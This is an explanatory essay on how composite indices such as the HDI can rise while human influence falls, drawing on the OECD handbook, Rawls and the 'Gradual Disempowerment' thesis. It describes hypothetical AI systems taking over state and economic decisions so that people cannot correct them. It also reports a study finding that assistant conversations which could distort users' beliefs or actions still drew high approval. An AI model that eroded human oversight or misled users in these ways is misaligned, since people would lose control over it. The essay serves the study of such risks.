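# Compensatory aggregation in composite indices and how it can hide lost human influence

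## How a composite index can rise while human influence falls

A composite index combines measures of different things into a single score. For example, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines health, education and income into a score between 0 and 1 for each country. Governments, researchers and journalists use such scores to rank countries and track them over time.

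A hypothetical country's headline score is the simple average of its scores for income, health and human influence. Income and health measure welfare, meaning how well people fare. Human influence is people's ability to affect what their economy, culture and state do. All three scores start at 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Start | Ten years later | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
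| Health | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| Influence | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| **Headline score** | **0.60** | **0.70** | **+0.10** |

The influence score has halved, but the headline index has risen by a sixth. Once income and health have reached 0.90, no loss of influence can pull the index below its starting value of 0.60, because the average would still be 0.60 if influence fell to zero. A hidden loss is a fall in influence during which the headline index stays level or rises.

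### From raw data to a headline score

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is the main technical guide to building composite indices. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that compares statistics for its member countries, prepared it with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Its main authors were Michela Nardo, Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola at the Centre, and Anders Hoffmann and Enrico Giovannini at the OECD. Giuseppe Munda of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona supplied the material on aggregation, which bears most directly on hidden losses. A first version appeared as an OECD working paper in 2005.

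The OECD published the handbook, but the views in it are the authors' own and do not state an official position of the OECD or the Commission. It is expert advice that index builders don't have to follow.

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* sets out ten steps, from developing a theoretical framework to presenting the results. Turning data into a score mainly involves four operations from these steps. The builder first chooses indicators, each of which is one measured quantity, such as life expectancy. A dimension, such as health, may be measured by one indicator or several.

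The next step, normalisation, converts indicators in different units to a common scale. A common method subtracts a minimum from the observed value and divides the result by the difference between a maximum and that minimum. If the builder fixes the minimum and maximum in advance, they are called the indicator's goalposts. Suppose the health score depends only on life expectancy, with goalposts of 40 and 90 years. A life expectancy of 70 then gives (70 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.60, and one of 85 gives 0.90, the two health scores in the example.

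The builder then assigns weights. Most indices give every variable the same weight. The OECD handbook points out that this is still a weighting, and it describes all weights as essentially value judgements. Finally, the builder chooses an aggregation rule, the formula or procedure that combines the dimensions. The usual rule multiplies each normalised score by its weight and adds up the results, with weights that sum to 1. With a weight of one third each, scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30 give 0.70.

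Compensability is the degree to which a high value in one dimension can offset a low value in another. The handbook illustrates it with two imaginary countries and four components: inequality, environmental degradation, GDP per person and unemployment. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. A simple average gives both countries 6, even though their social conditions have little in common.

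A simple average lets a gain in one part fully offset an equal loss in another. In the three-part example, 0.01 more health makes up for 0.01 less influence, whether influence stands at 0.60 or is close to zero. This ratio is the index's rate of substitution. With goalposts of 40 and 90 years, fifteen more years of life expectancy exactly cancel a fall in influence from 0.60 to 0.30. The exchange follows from the goalposts and the weights, so it can arise without anyone having judged it fair. Other formulas permit less offsetting (a geometric mean would put the later score at about 0.62), and the handbook says builders should discuss whether to allow any.

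The guide is meant for indices that compare and rank countries, and it lists the time dimension among the subjects that need more attention in future versions. This gap matters here because a hidden loss of influence is a change within one country over time. A country can lose influence and still keep its rank if the countries ranked near it are losing influence too.

### Living well without much say: Hong Kong

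Welfare and influence often go together, so they are easy to confuse, but in Hong Kong welfare has risen while influence has fallen. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Trends Table* (2025) lists the territory's HDI as 0.937 in 2015, 0.950 in 2020, a peak of 0.961 in 2021, and 0.955 in 2023. In 2023 Hong Kong ranked joint eighth in the world with the Netherlands. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025) gives its life expectancy as 85.5 years, longer than in any country ranked above it, and its income per person as $69,436, adjusted for purchasing power.

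By contrast, Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties around the world, gives Hong Kong 9 points out of 40 for political rights and 41 out of 100 overall (*Hong Kong*, 2026). The overall score is one point higher than the year before, so these figures show a low level but not a recent fall. CIVICUS (2026), which monitors conditions for civil society, covers the longer trend. It describes Hong Kong as a former bastion of press freedom where the media now rarely criticise the authorities and people have no space to protest, and it places the territory in its worst category, "closed".

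These records are consistent, because a resident can expect a long life and a good income while having little say in how the territory is run. Freedom ratings depend more on judgement than life expectancy does, and political rights are only one part of influence as defined above. Still, no plausible correction to the freedom ratings would make the HDI evidence about who governs.

The same divergence appears worldwide. The global HDI rose from 0.707 in 2010 to 0.756 in 2023 in UNDP's series. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) reports that global freedom declined in 2025 for the twentieth year in a row, with 54 countries losing ground and 35 gaining. The HDI has since nearly stalled. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) puts the rise in 2025 at 0.001, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. The HDI measures only health, education and income, so this slowdown should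 not be read as a measure of lost freedom.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that advances in AI could make this divergence widespread without a sudden machine takeover. It says people keep institutions roughly in line with human interests in two ways. They do so deliberately, through votes, strikes and choices about what to buy, and incidentally, because economies, cultures and states cannot run without human work and cooperation. For example, labour has received around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and workers spend that money on things that people want. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose this incidental influence, and their deliberate influence weakens too. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to taxpayers.

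They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence while their living conditions stay good or improve. In absolute disempowerment, their living conditions also worsen, or they lose basic freedom and autonomy.

In the relative form, labour's share of income would shrink towards zero and AI systems would make a growing share of the decisions about what the economy produces, but people might still live well from capital, public redistribution or a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues expect growth and apparent prosperity to hide the shift. In the absolute form, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until necessities became hard to afford.

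The paper compares a possible future for human culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but their cultures have little influence in the states around them. Human culture as a whole could likewise become livelier than ever but marginal. The paper concedes that this would not obviously be bad in itself, but objects that people would be far less able to steer how culture developed. At the extreme, cultural life would become unintelligible to people or would actively manipulate them.

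The state is the most awkward case for anyone building an index. Kulveit and colleagues picture a government that has handed much of its administration, policing and justice to AI systems. Crime and petty corruption are down, tax revenue is up, and public services are more efficient. Elections still take place, but politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. The officials who could have explained a decision or refused an order are gone. Oversight boards still exist but need more AI to follow what they oversee. Protest loses its force because the state no longer depends on the protesters and can anticipate what they will do. The state serves its citizens well for now, but they cannot change its course. In the most extreme version, the state would treat human involvement as a security risk and subject people to rules they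 could not understand.

Relative and absolute disempowerment would leave different traces in the data. Relative disempowerment is the case in the worked example, where welfare rises, influence falls and the headline index still rises. Absolute disempowerment would eventually reduce health and household consumption, so even an index of pure welfare should register it, but only after people had lost the influence they needed to respond. An income indicator based on GDP per person might miss even that decline, since the paper describes people going short of necessities in an economy that still looks rich.

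### Three ways to hide the loss

An index can fail to show a fall in influence for three reasons. The table shows each one using the example, with the true value of influence falling from 0.60 to 0.30 in every case.

| What the builder does | What goes into the index for influence | Headline score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves influence out | Nothing | 0.60 → 0.90 |
| Measures it by an outcome | Quality of public services, assumed to go from 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.60 → 0.90 |
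| Averages it away | 0.60 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.70 |

The simplest way a composite index can rise while human influence falls is by not measuring that influence. The HDI covers a long and healthy life, knowledge and a decent standard of living, so a change in political or economic control can move it only through those three. This is not a fault in an index of human development as UNDP defines it, but readers go wrong when they take a rising HDI as a sign that a society is doing well in every respect. Dimensions that are hard to measure are likely to be omitted, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* warns that ignoring them can lead to inappropriate policies.

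The problem is harder to spot when an index measures influence by an outcome, because the index then has a dimension labelled "influence". An index builder who wants to cover the state but lacks data on citizens' control may use crime rates, tax revenue or the speed of public services instead. In the state that Kulveit and colleagues describe, all of these improve as citizens lose control, so the "influence" score rises. The handbook recommends caution with such proxies and suggests checking them through correlation where the data permit. That check may mislead here. Past data come from a world in which governments depended on their citizens, and good services and public influence may have gone together because of that dependence. A strong correlation in those data would not guarantee that the proxies still tracked influence once the dependence had ended.

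Indicators of formal procedure have a similar weakness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, describes a condition in which formal authority persists while effective influence has disappeared. Turnout and the regularity of elections could hold steady as that influence disappears. The analysis scores influence separately, from 0 for no meaningful agency to 1 for strong effective influence. The scores in the worked example likewise measure what people can actually bring about.

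Averaging away happens at the last step, after the builder has done everything else properly. The indicator is good and the 0.30 is correct, but the final sum hides the loss. The OECD handbook warns that an index may disguise serious failings in some dimensions if its construction is not transparent. Transparency alone does not remove the danger, since the method in the example is completely open and the headline score still rises. It does let anyone who looks up the components find the 0.30, whereas with the other two failures the components don't show the loss.

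A stricter aggregation rule can help only when the index measures a fall in influence but gains in other dimensions offset it. It cannot restore a dimension that the builder never included. It also cannot reveal a loss of influence if the proxy for influence is rising, because all three scores it combines are then rising.

### A contested forecast

Gradual disempowerment through AI is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical parallels, and the version of their paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 is labeled a position paper in its title. They do not measure human influence over time, and they say that many of the systems in question have no external reference point to measure against. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define the concept clearly,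 and warns that the decreases in control may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded their authority.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this scenario unlikely to unfold as described. He finds it too technologically deterministic because its feedback loops only reinforce the danger and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict, mobilisation and changes of attitude to redirect the path, as they have with earlier technologies. This is a serious objection to the forecast, but it doesn't affect the measurement problem. The average of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30 is 0.70 whatever AI does, and Hong Kong's HDI rose for reasons unrelated to machines making decisions. Jedlička's argument makes the measurement problem somewhat more important, because the opposition he expects has to come from people who notice that they are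 losing influence, and a headline score that rises throughout the loss would give them less reason to look for it.

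## Deciding whether gains in welfare may offset lost influence

In the worked example, averaging treats gains of 0.30 in both income and health as more than enough to offset a loss of 0.30 in influence. Whether that is a fair exchange is a question of values. The builder should settle it before choosing a formula, because any formula that produces a single score already implies an answer. Builders who wait until they have seen the results may pick the formula that gives the ranking they expected.

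### What a weight means

According to the OECD handbook, weights in both additive and geometric indices express trade-offs. They help set the rate of substitution, which is how large a gain in health or income makes up for a given loss of influence. Yet people who build an index and give income, health and influence a weight of one third each usually mean that the three matter equally, and readers take the weights that way too.

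The gain in life expectancy needed to offset a loss of influence depends on the goalposts, so it does not measure how important either one is. If the builder lowers the minimum for life expectancy from 40 to 20 years, each year adds less to the health score, and offsetting a fall in influence from 0.60 to 0.30 takes 21 more years of life expectancy instead of 15. That is a 40% increase, even though the weights are still one third each and nobody has changed their mind about how much health matters.

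Giving influence a larger weight means that larger gains in income and health are needed to offset its loss, but they can still offset it. Suppose income and health share the remaining weight equally. The headline score in the example then rises unless influence has at least half the total weight. At exactly half, the score stays at 0.60, and a two-point gain in health offsets a one-point loss of influence. If income and health later reached 1.00, the score would rise above 0.60 even though influence was still at 0.30.

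In a geometric index, the gain in health needed to offset a loss of influence depends on the scores as well as the weights. With equal weights, an equal gain in health offsets a small loss of influence when both scores are 0.60. When health is at 0.90 and influence at 0.30, the gain must be three times as large as the loss.

Some methods of choosing weights make it easy to confuse importance with willingness to trade. In the analytic hierarchy process, people judge which of two indicators is more important, and by how much on a scale from 1 to 9, and their answers are converted into weights. The handbook warns that these weights measure willingness to give up one thing for another, and that reading them as importance could mislead. Someone who rates influence as three times as important as income has not agreed that a gain of 0.03 in income makes up for a loss of 0.01 in influence.

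According to the handbook, if the builders of an index decide that economic gains cannot compensate for a loss of social cohesion, neither an additive nor a geometric index is suitable, and they need a method that does not allow compensation. The same reasoning applies to a loss of human influence.

### Preferential independence

Adding up weighted scores also assumes preferential independence, meaning that the trade-off between two dimensions does not depend on the level of a third. The OECD handbook calls this a very strong condition and says that a proper additive index exists only if its indicators meet it. In the handbook's ecological example of a failure, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone together harm plant growth far more than the sum of their separate effects, so an index that adds them up is biased.

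Using a weighted geometric mean instead of an arithmetic mean still means assuming that the rate of substitution between influence and health does not depend on income. The logarithm of a weighted geometric mean is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores, so with fixed weights this rate depends only on the influence and health scores.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey argues in *On Human Development Indicators*, a 2018 discussion paper for UNDP, that an extra year of life is worth more to someone who can spend it with a good income and education. That alone does not violate preferential independence, which allows health to become more valuable as income rises, provided that influence becomes more valuable in the same proportion.

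For influence, income and health, the condition looks doubtful at low scores:

- **Influence against health, as income varies.** Take two countries where influence and health both stand at 0.60, but income is 0.20 in one and 0.90 in the other. People who cannot afford food or medicine may give up a good deal of influence for better health. People in the rich country have less reason to, yet the condition requires the same rate in both.
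- **Influence against income, as health varies.** Someone who is seriously ill needs money for treatment and may have little energy for politics, so illness probably lowers the price they put on influence.
- **Income against health, as influence varies.** Where people have little influence, those in power can more easily take their income away. An extra amount of income may then be worth less, compared with a year of good health, than it would be where people can defend what they earn.

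These thought experiments suggest that a single trade-off rate may be tolerable for comfortable countries but misleading for very poor ones. An index builder could check this by offering survey respondents the same trade at different levels of the third dimension. In the worked example, income and health never drop below 0.60, so the single rate is doubtful at the end of the decade, when influence has fallen to 0.30.

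### The case against free offsetting

Under free offsetting, a large enough gain in welfare makes up for any loss of influence, always at the same rate. The argument against it has three premises:

1. Influence matters in itself, apart from what people obtain by using it.
2. Influence lets people correct later harm to their welfare.
3. People who lose influence may be unable to regain it.

If these are true, it is wrong to let welfare offset lost influence at a fixed rate. As influence gets scarcer, it should take a larger welfare gain to offset the same loss, or at some point no welfare gain should be enough.

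In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) gives reasons to think that influence matters in itself. He argues that self-government gives each citizen an equal voice in settling basic social conditions, strengthens people's sense of their own worth, and trains them to weigh interests other than their own. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that humanity would suffer an enormous loss of potential if it could no longer direct economic resources towards ends of its choosing, even if quality of life did not fall.

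Many liberals value political influence mainly for what it protects. In his later lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) grants that the role of the political liberties is perhaps largely instrumental. Someone who values influence for its own sake can still give up some of it for other goods, as people give up leisure or time with friends when they take a demanding job. So this premise supports giving influence a substantial weight, but it doesn't show that offsetting is wrong.

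The argument from later harm works even if influence has no value of its own. An index measures how healthy people are this year, but not how secure their health is. Suppose health stands at 0.90 and a bad policy cuts it to 0.50. If people can force a reversal within two years, the total loss is 0.80, or 0.40 a year for two years. If it takes them ten years, the loss is 4.00. The extra loss of 3.20 is greater than the 3.00 gained from having had health at 0.90 instead of 0.60 for a decade.

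Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst states and economies of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. If AI replaces that human involvement, this limit may disappear. A builder with a perfect forecast of future welfare could leave influence out of the index. Nobody has such a forecast, so a measure of influence has to stand in for part of what it would contain.

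The strongest reason for a hard limit on lost influence is that the loss may be irreversible. Rawls observes that political power accumulates quickly, and that those who gain an advantage can often use the state and its laws to keep it. Still, people have regained influence, as when Spain held free elections in 1977 after four decades of dictatorship and South Koreans won back direct presidential elections in 1987. Those governments needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need and so make the loss of influence effectively irreversible. The risk that a decline in political freedom will be permanent therefore varies from case to case, and is much higher where rulers do not need the people they rule.

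### Rawls's priority of basic liberties

Rawls took the strictest position on this kind of exchange. His first principle of justice gives every person an equal right to a set of basic liberties. His second requires that social and economic inequalities benefit the least advantaged and attach to positions open to everyone. He puts the principles in lexical order, which means that economic benefits count only once society has satisfied the principle of equal liberty.

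No set of weights can reproduce such an order. Rawls notes that a continuous numerical function cannot, in general, represent it. Even if influence had a weight of 0.99 and health a weight of 0.005, a gain of about 0.20 in health would still make up for a loss of 0.001 in influence.

The rule covers cases like the worked example, in which the same people become richer and lose influence. In his 1981 lecture, Rawls says that a basic liberty may give way only to other basic liberties, even when the people who lose the liberty would gain from the restriction. On his view, a government may not deny a group its political liberties on the grounds that the group might block policies needed for growth.

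However, this priority doesn't cover all human influence. Rawls gives it to particular liberties, not to liberty as such: freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights that belong to the rule of law. He leaves control over the means of production off the list. An index builder therefore can't cite him to protect some parts of an influence score, such as workers' bargaining power or consumers' effect on what firms produce.

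Rawls argues that political liberties should have "fair value", meaning that everyone, whatever their wealth or position, should have a fair opportunity to hold office and influence political decisions, in addition to formal rights. A country that kept holding elections after their results stopped mattering would presumably fail this test. But Rawls was worried about rich citizens having more influence than poor ones, and his standard requires equality among citizens. It is less clear what it requires when all citizens lose influence together.

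He does allow exchanges between liberties. For instance, a bill of rights limits what a majority can decide in order to make other freedoms more secure. An index builder who follows him could let the indicators of basic liberties partly offset one another, but not let income or health offset any of them.

Rawls also limits the priority to "reasonably favorable conditions", in which a society could establish the liberties effectively if it had the political will. These conditions depend on the society's culture, its experience of running institutions and its level of economic development, which need not be especially high. Where these conditions are absent, Rawls accepts restrictions on the liberties only as far as necessary to bring about a society in which everyone can enjoy them.

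The country in the worked example would have trouble claiming this exception. Its influence score was 0.60 when it was poorer, so its people could evidently exercise that much influence at that income. Its later wealth weakens the claim further, because Rawls expects people to put liberty first once they have met their basic material needs.

### The case for allowing some offsetting

People often give up influence for comfort. Millions have moved to the Gulf states for higher wages although they cannot vote there, and many citizens of democracies don't use the vote they have. Rawls imagines people who would give up certain political rights for significant economic gains, but his principles forbid the exchange. He defends this partly by predicting that in a just society, once people's basic needs are met, they would feel no strong urge to trade liberty for wealth. He supports this psychological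 claim with argument rather than data. The strict priority of liberty over wealth is hard to defend as an account of what people in existing societies want.

People's choices to migrate or stop voting don't justify unrestricted offsetting either. A migrant usually remains a citizen of another country and can return there, an option that a whole population doesn't have when it loses influence. One person who stops voting also barely changes how much influence the population has. Finally, small individual choices are weak evidence of how much welfare people would want in exchange for a fall in their influence score from 0.60 to 0.30.

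Builders who appeal to what people accept should therefore find out how large a gain people would require in return for lost influence. The OECD handbook describes conjoint analysis, in which people rank whole scenarios and researchers infer trade-offs from the rankings. This could show how much health people want in exchange for influence, but not whether the exchange is acceptable at all, because the method assumes that one thing can compensate for another. When the weights concern broad political questions, such as the economy against the environment, the handbook describes ordinary voters as the right experts to ask.

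Another objection to strict priority is that it lets a trivial loss of influence outweigh a large gain in welfare. If one country scores 0.60 on influence, income and health, and another scores 0.59 on influence and 0.90 on the other two, strict priority for influence ranks the first country higher. The 0.01 gap is probably smaller than the error in any measure of influence, so that error could decide the ranking.

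Taylor (2003), in *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty*, points out that high importance does not establish absolute priority. Rawls often shows that the liberties serve something very important, such as self-respect, and concludes from this that they must come before everything else. Taylor asks why very small restrictions, applied equally to everyone, would threaten anyone's self-respect. He also notes that stable democracies differ considerably in their laws on libel, obscenity and incitement, which suggests that people can live with some variation in free speech.

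Taylor still thinks one of Rawls's arguments can work. It starts from people's interest in forming and revising their own aims under free conditions, and ranks that interest above all others. Taylor rebuilds the argument on Kant's idea of autonomy. A reader who shares that ideal has a reason for strict priority, but the designers of an index meant for a wide public can't assume that everyone does.

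Rawls anticipated a similar objection to his rule for economic inequality, namely that a billion dollars for the better off could depend on whether the worst off gained or lost a penny. He replied that such cases do not arise in real societies, because just institutions tie people's prospects together. An index builder can't use this reply, since the index has to produce a ranking from whatever data it is given.

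Rawls says lexical order works only if the first principle makes definite demands that a society can meet. Otherwise the later principles never apply. A society can meet the demand for a set of equal liberties, but an influence score can almost always rise further, so an index that put this score first would use income and health only to break ties. It would be better, and more faithful to his idea, to set a level of influence that counts as enough and let the other dimensions matter once a country has reached it. Rawls also concedes that a lexical order cannot, in general, be strictly correct, and offers it as an approximation for certain conditions.

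The last objection is that people may freely choose to delegate. Rawls gives the example of passengers who let a ship's captain steer because the captain knows more and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. If people hand decisions to a central bank, a doctor or an AI system for the same reasons, it seems wrong to count this as a loss.

Much depends on whether people can take back the decision to delegate. Human influence is the *ability* to affect what happens, so passengers who could replace the captain keep much of their influence even if they never steer. A good indicator should fall when people can no longer check the delegate's work, replace the delegate or do without one, but not merely because they delegate. The automated state that Kulveit and colleagues describe fails on these points. Its citizens may also never have agreed to the arrangement, and people born later certainly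 did not. The objection is a good reason to measure influence carefully, but it does not show that higher income makes up for a delegation that people cannot undo.

### Four usable answers

Builders can answer the question in four ways. The table applies each to the worked example and shows what they would have to defend.

| Answer | Result after ten years | What the builder has to defend |
|---|---|---|
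| Free offsetting | 0.70, up from 0.60 | A fixed price for influence at every level |
| Limited offsetting | About 0.62 with a geometric mean | How fast the price rises as influence falls |
| Offsetting only above a floor | No favourable verdict, with a floor of 0.40 | The position of the floor and the price above it |
| No common score | Income +0.30, health +0.30, influence −0.30 | The lack of an overall ranking |

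Letting welfare gains offset lost influence without limit suits an index that treats influence as one ingredient of a good life among others, in a setting where losses are small and people can recover them. The builder should publicly state the trade-off in ordinary units, which here is that fifteen more years of life expectancy make up for a fall in influence from 0.60 to 0.30. Builders who would be embarrassed to publish this should not use a simple average with these weights and goalposts.

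Limited offsetting makes each further loss of influence harder to make up for. Fleurbaey defends this approach for income, health and education because he thinks development should be balanced. The approach penalises a country that is rich in natural resources but leaves many people without adequate schools or health care. Fleurbaey adds that a very low score in a key area can make the others irrelevant, because life becomes too hard. That argument is harder to apply to influence. People in Hong Kong have little say in how the territory is run, but their long lives and high incomes clearly still matter. A steep penalty for low influence therefore has to be justified by the danger that people will be unable to protect their welfare later. Even with such a penalty, a large enough gain elsewhere may hide the loss, as it does in the example.

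A floor on influence is the natural choice for builders who think that a loss of influence could become permanent, or who want a workable version of Rawls's priority. They should set the floor above the level at which people could no longer reverse the decline. Nobody knows exactly where that level is, so they need to explain their choice and leave a margin for measurement error. Above the floor, they still have to decide how much gain in welfare offsets a given loss of influence, and the index can still hide losses. With a floor of 0.40, influence could fall from 0.60 to 0.41 while a simple average rose from 0.60 to 0.74.

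Publishing separate scores instead of a common one suits builders who can't find a rate of exchange between welfare and influence that they are willing to defend. Rawls says that discussion has reached an impasse if someone insists that there is always a rate of exchange between any two human interests. Separate scores let people on both sides of that dispute use the same data, but they leave the hard judgement to readers. A minister choosing between two policies will still weigh health against influence, perhaps without saying how. The builder has to accept that, and must leave any overall ranking out of the press release, because it would probably be the first number anyone quoted.

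## Choosing indicators, scales and weights so that influence counts

A fall in influence can disappear from an index before the builder applies any aggregation rule. This happens if the indicator measures something else, if the scale removes a decline that all countries share, or if the weights give influence almost no effect on the score.

### Why satisfaction cannot stand in for influence

Satisfaction surveys are cheap and widely available, so an index builder who lacks data on influence may ask people whether they are happy with the systems that advise them or decide for them. Some of the best evidence against doing this comes from research on AI assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, held between 12 and 19 December 2025.

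The researchers looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements, personal decisions or actions to the AI. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what people value or what they do afterwards. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's, which is a lenient test on such a short scale.

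According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

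The approval figures come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three types. An index that used approval as its measure of influence would have scored these conversations as better than average.

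Approval fell well below average when the transcript suggested that users had relied on Claude's output to make a judgement or take an action at odds with their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Part of this drop comes from the method, because Sharma and colleagues used expressions of regret as one sign of such cases. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings. Asking people again later would therefore help only if they had noticed that something went wrong.

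The comparison has other weaknesses. People who click a rating button are not typical users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The study also concerns people's own beliefs and choices, so its rates do not directly measure influence over an economy or a state. Still, it clearly shows high approval where people may be giving up their own judgement. An index builder who uses satisfaction as a proxy has to assume that this does not happen.

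### Why AI adoption cannot stand in for lost influence

A rise in the share of government decisions or computer code that AI systems produce may not mean a loss of human influence. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that such adoption figures do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If programmers use AI to write all their code, they may still decide what the software does, and many people would welcome the extra work they get done.

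A rise in AI use from 40% to 90% of decisions could accompany a gain in human influence, a loss or no change, so the builder of an index does not know whether to count it as a plus or a minus. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about lost skills. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where they want to go, so they have not lost any power that matters to them.

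The OECD handbook advises index builders to start from what they want to measure rather than from the available data, and to check whether each indicator describes an input, a process or an output. AI adoption describes how decisions are made, but an indicator of influence has to measure whether people can change the result.

One such test from the forum post checks whether human overseers "rubber-stamp" AI decisions. The tester inserts examples that the overseers ought to flag and counts how many they miss. Suppose officials review an AI system's benefit decisions, and the tester plants 1,000 clear errors each time. If the officials catch 600 in the first year and 300 ten years later, this part of the influence score falls from 0.60 to 0.30, with a sampling error of about plus or minus three percentage points. The share of decisions made with AI could be the same in both years.

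A commenter on the post points out that such a test concentrates on failures the tester already expects and leaves out the institution around the overseer. An overseer may spot an error but stay silent for fear of liability, or report it and wait months for a response. A builder could partly meet this objection by counting an error as caught only if somebody corrected the decision within a fixed time. The measure would still miss errors that no human tester can recognise, and these may become more common as AI systems take on harder decisions.

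The post suggests two other signs of lost influence. People may become less able to predict what a system will do, which a researcher could test by asking officials to forecast its decisions. They may also report feeling disempowered. Such reports deserve attention, but their absence is weak evidence of influence, as shown by the Claude users who kept approving of conversations that had misled them. Researchers can still use adoption figures to decide where to look, and the post proposes combining them with interviews of people who use AI in a given sector.

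### Fixed goalposts and yearly rescaling

Converting a good indicator to a common scale can hide the change it measures. Suppose the country in the worked example has two neighbours, and influence halves in all three countries over ten years. The score falls from 0.60 to 0.30 in the example country, and from 0.70 to 0.35 and from 0.50 to 0.25 in its neighbours. The table shows the example country's results on five common scales.

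| Scale for influence | Start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goalposts of 0 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Rank among the three countries | 2nd | 2nd |
| Share of the leading country's score that year | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Position between that year's lowest and highest scores | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviations from that year's average | 0 | 0 |

Only the fixed goalposts show the fall. The other scales compare each country with the rest of the group in the same year, so a decline that every country shares cancels out. The index is even more misleading if its builder rescales influence every year but keeps fixed goalposts for income and health. Influence then stays at 0.50, and the simple average of the three dimensions rises from 0.57 to 0.77, twice as much as it would with the correct influence scores.

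Ranks and yearly rescaling are reasonable when the index only needs to show who is ahead this year. For comparisons over time, the OECD handbook notes that ranking discards information on levels, and it describes versions of the other methods that take the average or the minimum and maximum from a base year. But if the minimum and maximum come from the first year's data, later scores can fall outside 0 to 1. If they come from all years together, the builder must recalculate the whole series whenever a new extreme value appears.

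The World Bank recently changed its governance indicators for this reason. They draw on 35 sources, including surveys and expert assessments, and cover more than 200 economies. One of them, Voice and Accountability, measures perceptions of how far citizens can take part in choosing their government and hold it to account. Jiang, Jain and colleagues explain in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025) that the model used until the 2024 update set the world average at zero in every year, so if citizens everywhere had lost their voice at the same pace, no country's score would have changed.

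The December 2025 revision lets the world average change and converts each source the same way every year. It also introduces a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 represents an imaginary country with the worst possible value on every globally representative source and 100 represents one with the best. The Bank recalculated its estimates back to 1996 this way. The world average for Voice and Accountability is in the mid-50s. It rose slightly in the early years and drifted back around 2008 to 2010, but the margins of error overlap throughout.

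So although the old scale could not have shown a significant worldwide fall in voice, no such fall seems to have occurred. This can be consistent with the twenty consecutive years of decline that Freedom House reports, because many small national losses can produce a long run of yearly declines without pushing a world average beyond its margin of error. The two findings also rely on different sources, and Jiang and colleagues measure perceptions.

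For influence, the safest lower goalpost is a society whose people can change nothing, even if no such society exists. Taking the minimum from past data would mean assuming that influence cannot fall below the worst case so far. The drawback of such a low goalpost is that most countries' scores will be close together, so the dimension will have little effect on the ranking.

### Giving influence a block of its own

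How a builder groups the indicators can determine influence's share of the index before anyone discusses weights. In the worked example, two of the three equally weighted dimensions measure welfare and one measures influence, so welfare gets two thirds of the weight. The builder could instead combine income and health into a welfare block and give that block and influence half the weight each.

| Structure | Weight of influence | Headline score |
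|---|---|---|
| Three equal dimensions | 1/3 | 0.60 → 0.70 |
| Two equal blocks, arithmetic mean | 1/2 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Two equal blocks, geometric mean | 1/2 | 0.60 → 0.52 |

As the previous section showed, the arithmetic mean stays at 0.60 when influence has half the weight. The geometric mean of the two blocks, the square root of 0.90 × 0.30, falls to 0.52. A geometric mean of three equal dimensions would have risen to about 0.62, so in this case the weights determine whether even the stricter formula shows a decline.

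Giving every indicator equal weight is riskier still. The OECD handbook warns that this gives the most weight to the dimensions with the most variables. Statistical offices publish more data on health and income than on influence, so an index can end up with fewer influence indicators even if nobody decided that influence matters less. With eight welfare indicators and two influence indicators, influence gets only a fifth of the weight, and the later score in the example becomes 0.78.

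Some index builders also give more weight to statistically reliable data with broad coverage. The handbook cautions that this favours information that is easy to obtain. In an index of this kind, it would penalise influence a second time, because influence is the hardest dimension to measure and would lose weight for that reason.

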